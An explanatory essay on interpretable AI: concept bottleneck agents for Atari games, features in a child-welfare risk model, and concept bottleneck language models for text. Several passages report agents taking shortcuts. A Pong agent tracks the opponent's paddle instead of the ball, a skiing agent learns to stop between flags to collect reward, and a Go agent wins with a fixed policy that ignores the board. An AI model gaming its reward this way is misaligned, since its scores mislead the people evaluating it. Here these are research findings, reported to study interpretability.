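Whether a byte of RAM has a fixed meaning depends on the game. In the AtariAge forum thread *What does the 128byte RAM contains when the game is running?*, Atari programmers explain that the console imposes no standard layout. The processor keeps its list of return addresses in the same 128 bytes as the game's variables. Complicated games also reuse bytes, so when a different kind of enemy replaces a dead one, the same byte may describe a completely different attribute. One programmer thought such reuse unlikely in a game as simple as Pong.

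The programmers also mention games that never store an object's horizontal position as a number in memory, because counters in the graphics chip track it. For those games, the memory does not hold the complete state, contrary to the description in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. Pong does store the ball's position in memory, and *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, changes those bytes to make the ball drift up, down, left or right.

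Once someone has worked out how a game uses its memory, they can record it in a short table. Data Crystal's *Adventure (Atari 2600)/RAM map* does this for a game in which the player explores rooms and meets dragons. Hexadecimal address 0A holds the player's room, 0B the horizontal position and 0C the vertical position. Addresses 24 to 28 hold the room, position, direction and state of a dragon called Rhindle, and 29 to 2D hold the same properties, in the same order, for another dragon called Yorgle.

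Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) made such tables for 22 games in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They needed the objects' true positions to test whether networks trained on the screen had learned where the objects were. They made the tables by consulting source code and commented disassemblies, which are listings of a game's machine instructions with notes by people who have studied them. The tables cover 308 variables, only six of them for Pong: the ball's two coordinates, the vertical positions of the two paddles and the two scores.

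*OCAtari*, by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, extended this work into software that reports the objects on the screen. Its tools include scripts that search the memory for correlations. For example, a byte that rises and falls with the height of the ball may hold that height.

In Pong, correlation alone could mislabel a memory byte, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the paddle's byte would match the ball's height almost as well as the ball's own byte does. A safer test is to change a byte and see what moves. *HackAtari* makes the ball drift by changing bytes in memory, and those bytes pass the test because the ball itself moves.

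Anyone who has the table can find the ball more easily in the raw memory than in the pixels, which require handwritten rules or a trained detector.

### Two layers of concepts

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used OCAtari to build agents that decide from objects and relations. They call them Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, because one layer of concepts feeds another. An agent is built in four steps:

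1. **Extract the objects.** For each object, the agent receives its category, current and previous coordinates, size, colour and orientation.
2. **Compute the relations.** Fixed functions turn these properties into distances, speeds, velocities and similar quantities. People write the functions, so training doesn't change what a distance means.
3. **Learn to choose actions.** A network with two layers of 64 units learns from reward which action to take, given the relations and, where useful, the object properties.
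4. **Distil the network into a decision tree.** An existing algorithm, VIPER, trains a tree to imitate the network's choices. The tree then plays the game.

The first two steps make up the concept predictor g, and the tree is the label predictor f. A person can follow the tree's decision branch by branch. In a skiing game, one tree output RIGHT because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally, which anyone can check on the screen. Pong's action names need some translation because they include RIGHT and LEFT, although the paddle moves only up and down.

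Delfosse and colleagues trained concept agents on nine Atari games and compared them with ordinary networks that received the pixels. In Pong, the concept agents averaged 17.2 points and the pixel agents 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play. The researchers report that their agents performed at least as well as the pixel agents in every game, but in Boxing this was true only of the agents that kept all their concepts. The concept agents scored 97.1 with all concepts and 69.0 after the researchers removed those they considered unimportant, while the pixel agents scored 90.3.

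### The opponent's paddle

The tree revealed a problem that the Pong scores did not show. At the moment the researchers examined, the tree's output depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This is a strange way to play, since an agent has to hit the ball and the opponent's paddle is on the other side of the screen.

The researchers then found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. To measure how closely, they let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation was 99.6 per cent, the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 99.5 per cent, and Kendall's correlation was 96.4 per cent. Ignoring ties, Kendall's correlation means that if the ball is higher at one moment than at another, the opponent's paddle is too in about 98 per cent of cases.

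In the invented moment above, the ball and the opponent's paddle are both well above the agent's paddle. The rules "move towards the ball's height" and "move towards the opponent's height" therefore produce the same action, as they would at most other moments, so reward does little to favor the first rule. The ball's height and the opponent's height are probably less correlated against a skilled agent, which scores only when the opponent's paddle is in the wrong place, but the two rules would still agree most of the time.

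Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable guide. This explanation fits the pixel agents better than the concept agents, whose objects were read from the game's memory.

To test the finding, the team used a version of Pong in which the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. The concept agents and the pixel agents both fell to the level of random play. Pixel agents trained with another learning method, DQN, had similar drops. An agent that had easily beaten its opponent could no longer return the ball, although it was as visible as before.

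Delfosse and colleagues had made saliency maps, which they call importance maps, for the pixel agents. The maps marked the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle as relevant, which looked like sensible play. They weren't necessarily wrong, since an agent might use the opponent's paddle to find the right height and the ball for something else, such as timing. But they could not show that the agent depended on the opponent to find that height.

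Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test because the pixel agents never saw such images in training and might fail for that reason alone. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so its height no longer tracks the ball while the ball travels towards the agent. They take the results of both versions as evidence against relying on importance maps.

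A different choice of concepts would have ruled out the shortcut of following the opponent. For Pong, Ye and colleagues prompted a vision-language model for seven values about the ball and the right paddle, and none about the opponent. An agent limited to those values could not use the shortcut, but studying that agent would not have revealed that other agents do.

### Removing the opponent from the list

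Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent without it. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. It averaged 17.5 points in the ordinary game, about the same as before, so it did not need the opponent's position to win. It returned the ball at steep angles, which made the ball hard for the opponent to reach.

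Here the researchers changed which concepts the model could use, so they had to retrain f. In an intervention on a knee X-ray, the doctor corrects one value for one patient and leaves the model unchanged. One could also train a pixel agent with the opponent hidden, but only after suspecting that the opponent mattered.

Removing a concept also removes its legitimate uses. A good human player looks at where the opponent is before choosing an angle, and an agent without the concept of the opponent's position can't. In Pong, this repair did not measurably lower the score because the built-in opponent is weak against steep shots, but it might against a better opponent.

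Delfosse and colleagues found a second fix, which keeps the opponent on the list and adds a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Points are rare at the start of training because winning one takes a steep shot, and the agent has to hit the ball with the edge of its paddle to get one. They estimate the chance of a winning shot at about 3 per cent per attempt, and a random agent needed 2,230 steps on average to win a point. The added reward reduced this to about 820 steps, and the resulting agents did not rely on the opponent.

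Rewards built from named concepts can still go wrong. In the skiing game, the team first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between them. Every term in this reward was readable, but people noticed the mistake only when they watched the agent ski. The team then added a reward for speed. With guidance of this kind, the agents scored −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human and about −23,000 for the pixel agents.

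### Later variants and an empty concept layer

Newer software makes it easier to look for the Pong shortcut. *JAXtari* (2026) includes versions of the game in which the opponent moves at random, stops after returning the ball, or stands at a different horizontal position. An agent that follows the opponent's height should fail when the opponent moves at random but cope when the opponent is only shifted sideways. An agent that has only learned what the usual screen looks like might fail in both cases.

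*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) reports a different kind of shortcut in agents that play Go on a 7 by 7 board. A program sorts the network's activations into 64 groups, which serve as concepts but have no human names. The policy receives only the number of the group that the current position belongs to. One agent, trained to imitate an expert program, won 98 per cent of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program. Yet during play, every position fell into the same group, so the policy received no information about the board. The agent had learned a fixed way of playing that happened to beat this opponent.

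This case is more extreme than Pong, where the agent at least used a concept that tracked the ball. In both cases, the agent's score looked excellent but did not show how the agent won.

Pravetz also measured how much individual groups mattered by replacing the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a given group was active. For one agent, randomising moves in the most common group, which covered 33.0 per cent of positions, reduced the win rate from 100 to 90.6 per cent. Randomising moves in a group that covered 15.4 per cent of positions reduced it to 51.8 per cent. How often an agent uses a concept is therefore a poor guide to how much its win rate depends on that concept. In the Atari game Breakout, the same method produced agents that played no better than chance, which Pravetz attributes to the game's lack of naturally separate situations.

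### Why trees need relations

Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that received the objects without the relations. The neural versions did clearly worse in only one of the nine games, Seaquest, while the tree versions did worse in six.

This is because a network can compute a distance from its inputs. If p is the height of the agent's paddle and b is the height of the ball, a unit with weights 1 and −1 computes p − b. A decision tree of this kind tests one number at a time against a threshold (for example, "is b below 80?") and cannot subtract one number from another.

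Suppose a decision tree has to move the paddle up whenever the ball is above it. If b and p are the vertical positions of the ball and paddle, measured from the top of the screen, this means whenever b is smaller than p. If the distance p − b is an input, the tree needs only one test and two leaves. If the tree has only b and p, it has to divide each into ranges. No leaf can then cover both "ball and paddle at 1" and "ball and paddle at 3", because its ranges would also include "ball at 1, paddle at 3", where the paddle should move up.

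Each height at which the two can be level therefore needs its own end point. The same argument applies to the cases in which the ball is exactly one pixel above the paddle. For n possible heights, an exact tree needs

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

end points. With four heights, that is 7. The paddle's vertical position in Pong runs from 34 to 190, which gives 157 heights, and if the ball has the same range, the tree needs 313 end points for a rule that takes one short sentence.

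A smaller tree can approximate the rule, but it will make mistakes near the boundary, and the exact tree would be tedious to read even though every input would have a clear name. The distance makes the decision readable, and it matches how a person would describe the game. The shortcut was also visible because the tree used a distance between two named objects. It would have been much harder to spot if it had been spread over dozens of tests on separate heights.

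### Beyond a perfect list of objects

The experiments depend on objects that OCAtari reads from memory almost without error. To simulate a less reliable detector, Delfosse and colleagues made the software miss objects 5 per cent of the time and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to each position coordinate. The agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But these were the neural versions, which can average over noisy inputs more easily than a tree with sharp thresholds.

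Real detectors may also make less random errors. For example, a detector that loses the ball whenever it passes in front of something of the same colour will fail at the same place every time. The team notes that detectors trained without labels can replace OCAtari once an agent has been trained, but that performance drops. Using the method outside games would require solving this problem first, because object positions in a street or a kitchen can't be read from memory.

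Some situations also can't be reduced to a list of objects and the distances between them. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player through a maze. A ghost 10 pixels away behind a wall may have to travel 60 pixels of corridor to reach the player, while another, 30 pixels away in the same corridor as the player, is the greater danger. An agent that receives only straight-line distances would run from the wrong ghost. Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding a path-finding method, which could supply the route length as another named relation. To calculate it, the agent would need the layout of the walls as well as the positions of the ghosts.

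## Child-welfare records and restaurant reviews: inputs that already come in words

The entries in a child-welfare record have English labels from the start, such as the child's age or the number of past referrals, whereas someone had to work out which bytes of Pong's memory stored the ball's position. If labels were enough to make an input readable, a simple model that used these entries would need no concept layer.

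Social workers in a Colorado county tried out such a model, a linear regression on 461 features. It estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years and gives a risk score from 1 to 20. Teams of social workers, known as screeners, use the score when they decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave 13 screeners a list showing how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The screeners found the list helpful in 91.8 per cent of their case analyses.

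The features on the list still caused trouble, even though people had selected them by hand and described them in ordinary language. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) looks back on this project and four others. It reports that most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation.

### "Role of child is sibling is FALSE"

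Every word in this feature is familiar, but a reader has to work out what it means. It looks like a product of one-hot encoding, which turns a column with several possible values, such as the child's role in the case, into a separate yes-or-no column for each value. Engineers do this because a linear regression accepts only numbers.

A FALSE can also change the score. The screeners' list used SHAP, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among its features. For a linear model with unrelated features, the contribution of each one is

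weight × (value − average value).

Suppose the weight for "role of child is sibling" is −2 and 30 per cent of the children in the data are siblings. For a child who is not a sibling, the feature is FALSE, which counts as 0, so its contribution is −2 × (0 − 0.3) = +0.6. The screener then reads that the risk is higher because "role of child is sibling" is false.

Overlapping features caused a different problem. The model had the child's age as a number and also a yes-or-no column for each age group. It could give a large weight to "less than 1 year old" and almost none to the numeric age, which would make age look unimportant in the list even though being an infant ranked high. The screeners also had a tool for changing feature values, and one wondered whether changing one feature would automatically change the others. It would not, so a user could set the age to six while "less than 1 year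 old" was still marked yes.

One screener understood a feature but still objected to it. The list showed that missing dates of birth for two parents lowered the risk, and the screener could not imagine why that would protect a child. The pattern may be real, perhaps because of how the county collects its records, but the feature's name doesn't explain it.

### Ten properties of a feature

To describe such problems, Zytek and colleagues separate ten properties. Some of their examples come from an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed:

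| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The feature correlates with the outcome | Horsepower |
| Model-compatible | The model can accept it without an error | A number instead of a colour name |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form used in training | Horsepower after rescaling |
| Readable | The reader knows the words or codes | "Age", but not "x12" |
| Human-worded | The wording is what the reader would naturally use | "The child has no siblings", but not "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
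| Understandable | It refers to something real that the reader can reason about | Age, but not log(humidity) |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it bears on the outcome | Horsepower, but not missing dates of birth |
| Abstract concept | Experts combine several measurements into one idea | "Participation" in an online course |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the original data | Average heart rate, shown with the heart-rate signal |
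| Simulatable | The reader can recalculate it from the original data | "Total miles travelled per year", but not "yearly miles travelled" |

Developers and theorists mostly need features that are predictive, compatible and model-ready. Screeners, doctors and people affected by a decision usually need features that are readable, human-worded and understandable. People who check a model for fairness may need either kind, depending on their training. The other four properties can help any of these groups.

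Preparing a feature for a model often makes it harder for people to understand. In a forest dataset shown by Zytek and colleagues, an elevation of 3,179 metres is rescaled to 0.784, the number of standard deviations it lies above the average. A forester could use the figure in metres, or the label "subalpine", but could do little with 0.784. Converting the features back before showing them to people solves this, so that "gender is female: TRUE" becomes "gender: female".

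Converting features into readable concepts can hide how a model uses them. Zytek and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime and that raises the predicted risk for Black people. A developer could fold race into a broad feature named "socioeconomic factors", which would be easy to read but would hide the model's use of race. Keeping only the features that seem meaningful to people is also risky, because it prevents a model from finding real patterns that nobody expected.

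The ten properties come from experience in five projects, and nobody has shown that features with more of them lead to better decisions. Of the 106 papers the team reviewed that mention interpretable features, only 30 offered any definition, and only one measured interpretability with a user study. The list is still useful because it shows how much we miss if we ask only whether a feature has a name.

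### Security logs and heart-rate traces

Two of the five projects involved experts who preferred the original data to the features that engineers had computed from them.

One project tried to detect malware that uses a domain generation algorithm. The attacker and the infected computer run the same program, so they produce the same list of internet addresses. The attacker registers one of them, and the infected computer tries each in turn until it connects. Most of these attempts fail, so the model used features such as the number of failed look-ups from each computer and the randomness of the addresses. Engineers computed these features from DNS logs, which record the look-ups.

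When the model raised an alarm, security analysts found the relevant log entries more useful than the features. The logs were more familiar to them, and they needed the specific addresses to decide whether an attack was under way. For example, a computer might have 300 failed look-ups because of malware, or because an old program keeps requesting a server that no longer exists. The count is the same, but the log shows 300 different strings of random letters if the cause is malware and one address repeated 300 times if it is the old program. The model still saved the analysts work by identifying which computers to investigate. The hard part for the designers was selecting the log entries behind each feature.

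The other project used models to predict complications after heart surgery. For *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with six clinicians from a children's hospital, who averaged 17 years of experience. The models summarised signals such as heart rate by their standard deviation (how much the values vary) or their trend (the slope of a line through them). The clinicians understood heart rate, but not what a "high" trend in it implied for the patient. All six wanted to check the original records behind the features that interested them, and one estimated that finding the records by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes.

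Such summaries can be the same for very different readings. Suppose a monitor takes ten heart-rate readings, of which nine are 120 and one is 60. The average is 114 and the standard deviation is 18. If the readings are instead 132 five times and then 96 five times, the average and standard deviation are the same. The single low reading may come from a loose sensor, while the lasting drop may need a doctor's attention. The difference is easy to see in a graph but not in these two features. One of the senior clinicians asked the designers to highlight periods with several unusual readings, since an isolated one could be an error.

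These cases show that an intermediate layer is not always easier to read than the data beneath it. They are weaker evidence against concept bottlenecks. Engineers chose the standard deviation and the trend to help a model predict, and neither project compared the original data with concepts the experts had chosen themselves, such as "sudden drop in heart rate". In the education project, the most useful features were abstract concepts such as participation, which combined measurements like hours of video watched and homework attempts. Users still needed to know where these concepts came from.

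The form of the original data also matters. The clinicians wanted heart rate as a graph, not a column of several thousand readings. They used the original records to judge whether the prediction made sense for the patient, a different task from following the calculation.

### When the columns are the concepts

If a table's columns already make sense to the reader, a model can use them as its concepts. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by making the concept predictor g the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The formula ŷ = f(g(x)) then becomes ŷ = f(x), as it did for the CartPole agent that received the four quantities directly. No network predicts the concepts in such a model, so any wrong value, such as a child's age that a screener has to correct, comes from the record itself.

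On this view, any ordinary regression on a table is a concept bottleneck model if a person would accept every column as a concept. Lipton's decomposability requires the same of inputs. In the child-welfare model, "age of child" meets this condition but "role of child is sibling" does not, so the model would need at least a fixed rule that converts the yes-or-no columns back into a single role.

Its 461 columns are also too many to read. After screeners complained about the length of the list, Zytek and colleagues changed their tool to show ten features by default. The model still calculated its score from all the features, so the ten shown might not account for the result. Barker and colleagues instead train f to make predictions from any subset of concepts, so a user can exclude concepts without retraining.

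Replacing an excluded value with zero would be ambiguous on its own, because a zero for "has siblings" would also describe an only child. The model f therefore receives a second list that marks which concepts are in use. If the user excludes the second of three concepts, f receives (c₁, 0, c₃, 1, 0, 1). On the bird photographs, 6 of the 28 groups of attributes were enough for the best accuracy. But when people chose the concepts themselves, they tended to prefer ones that were less informative about the species.

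### The legible input and the unreadable activations

People can read a restaurant review as it is. A language model receives it as a list of whole numbers, one for each word or part of a word, but a fixed table turns those numbers back into text. The network then converts the review into hundreds of unnamed activations, which are opaque to people, and uses them to decide whether the review is positive. A concept bottleneck for text makes the model base this decision on scores for phrases such as "overpriced" and "amazing flavors" instead. The scores are meant to explain the decision, since the reader can already understand the review.

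Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, build such a model in five steps:

1. **Write the concepts.** ChatGPT lists concepts for each class. For reviews from the website Yelp, which are either positive or negative, the team used 248.
2. **Score the training texts.** A separate network measures how similar each concept is to each review, much as CLIP does with phrases and photographs.
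3. **Correct the scores.** The program changes every negative score to zero. It does the same to every concept that ChatGPT wrote for a class other than the review's own.
4. **Train the concept layer.** The language model and a new layer on top of it learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. **Train the final layer.** A sparse set of weights turns the concept scores into a class. Negative scores become zero first, because a negative value for "overpriced" could mean either that the food was cheap or that the review did not mention the price.

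The third step uses the answer to change the concept labels. Suppose a customer loved the lobster but gave a negative review because of the price. The similarity scores are 0.5 for "overpriced" and 0.6 for "amazing flavors". ChatGPT wrote "amazing flavors" as a concept for positive reviews, so the correction keeps the 0.5 and replaces the 0.6 with 0. The training label now implies that the customer did not praise the food.

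| Test accuracy | Yelp reviews | Film reviews | News topics | DBpedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck without correction | 93.12% | 90.12% | 90.09% | 98.31% |
| Bottleneck with correction | 98.06% | 94.07% | 94.53% | 99.28% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 97.78% | 94.62% | 95.08% | 99.17% |

With the correction, the bottleneck is about as accurate as the ordinary model. Part of the gain must arise because the corrected scores reveal the class, as the species-level labels did for the birds. The accuracy figures therefore can't show that the correction made the scores better descriptions of the reviews.

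The human evaluation is more direct evidence. Online workers saw a concept alongside its highest-scoring texts and rated how well they matched on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for an alternative whose concept labels came from another language model. That alternative was at a disadvantage because it had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. On film reviews, both scored 3.47. The published ratings cover only the corrected version, so they can't be used to measure the correction's effect. Ratings of the highest-scoring texts also provide little evidence about whether middling scores are accurate.

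People can also check individual cases for mistakes by reading the texts. In one of the film reviews with the highest scores for "clever and unexpected humor", the reviewer complains that the jokes depend on knees in the crotch and spit in the eye. The network seems to have responded to the subject of humour rather than to the reviewer's opinion of it.

### Removing "overpriced"

Sun and colleagues also switched off the concept "overpriced" throughout the model, because people in different places have different ideas of a fair price. This changed the model's prediction for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, including one from a customer who liked the lobster tails but complained about the cost. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these reviews (79 per cent) as clearly stating that something was overpriced.

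The result supports the claim that the score affects the decision and mostly concerns price. But for the other 21 per cent, the model had relied on "overpriced" in reviews that did not clearly make that complaint. The new answers also may not be improvements. A customer who disliked a restaurant because of its prices still disliked it, so many of the new answers probably contradict the customer's rating. Such a change is easy to make with a named score and much harder with unnamed activations, but someone still has to decide whether it is justified.

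Generating text through a concept bottleneck is harder than classifying it, because a few concepts can't determine the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore add a side channel of unnamed activations and train it so that a simple classifier can't identify the concepts from it. When they set a concept such as "positive review" to a high value, the generated text matched that concept in 95 per cent of the Yelp samples, compared with 69 per cent when the side channel wasn't trained this way.

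### Newer designs

*Concept Layers* (2025) criticises text bottlenecks of this kind for relying on an outside language model to supply their concepts. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) let the network learn its own concepts at several layers and use language models only to name them afterwards. They treat the names as descriptions for people to inspect, and warn that a name can sound plausible even when the evidence for it is weak.

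On a task with 28 emotion labels, an ordinary model had an average F1 score of 0.523 and theirs had 0.459. When they attached the concept layers to a model already trained on the task and left that model unchanged, the score was 0.509. They test whether the concepts matter by setting the most influential ones to zero and comparing the effect with removing the same number at random. They acknowledge that a large difference shows that the decision relies on those values, but doesn't show that each value has a clear meaning.

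Text can also be the bottleneck itself. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model writes a caption for a photograph, and a text classifier predicts the photograph's class from the caption. The researchers took photographs from the 20 classes the model got wrong most often and added one phrase typical of the correct class to each caption. For flowers, accuracy rose from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent. This confirms that editing the caption changes the answer, but the researchers had to know the correct class to choose the phrase, and a user who needs the model's help would not know it.

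### What a list of scores leaves out

A list of concept scores can help someone question a model's classification of a text. In the email experiment by Bogani and colleagues, the concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", which people could look for in the message. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its answer and its concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer. The difference was barely significant, and the sparrow experiment found no significant difference of this kind, so the result needs repeating.

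The scores are a poor substitute for the text, however. The reviews "It used to be overpriced, but now it's fair" and "It used to be fair, but now it's overpriced" contain the same words but support opposite recommendations. A good concept predictor might give them different scores for "overpriced", but neither score would show that the prices had changed. The scores also omit which dish the customer meant, how the complaints relate to one another, and whether a compliment was sarcastic.

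A score is easier to check if the reader can trace it to the words that produced it, a property Zytek and colleagues call trackable. The text-writing model of Sun and colleagues allows this by colouring each word according to a named concept's activation at that point. In one review, the colour is neutral at "zero" and strongly positive once the model has read "zero complaints". A saliency map could mark the same two words, but the colours also show which concept the words affected and in which direction.
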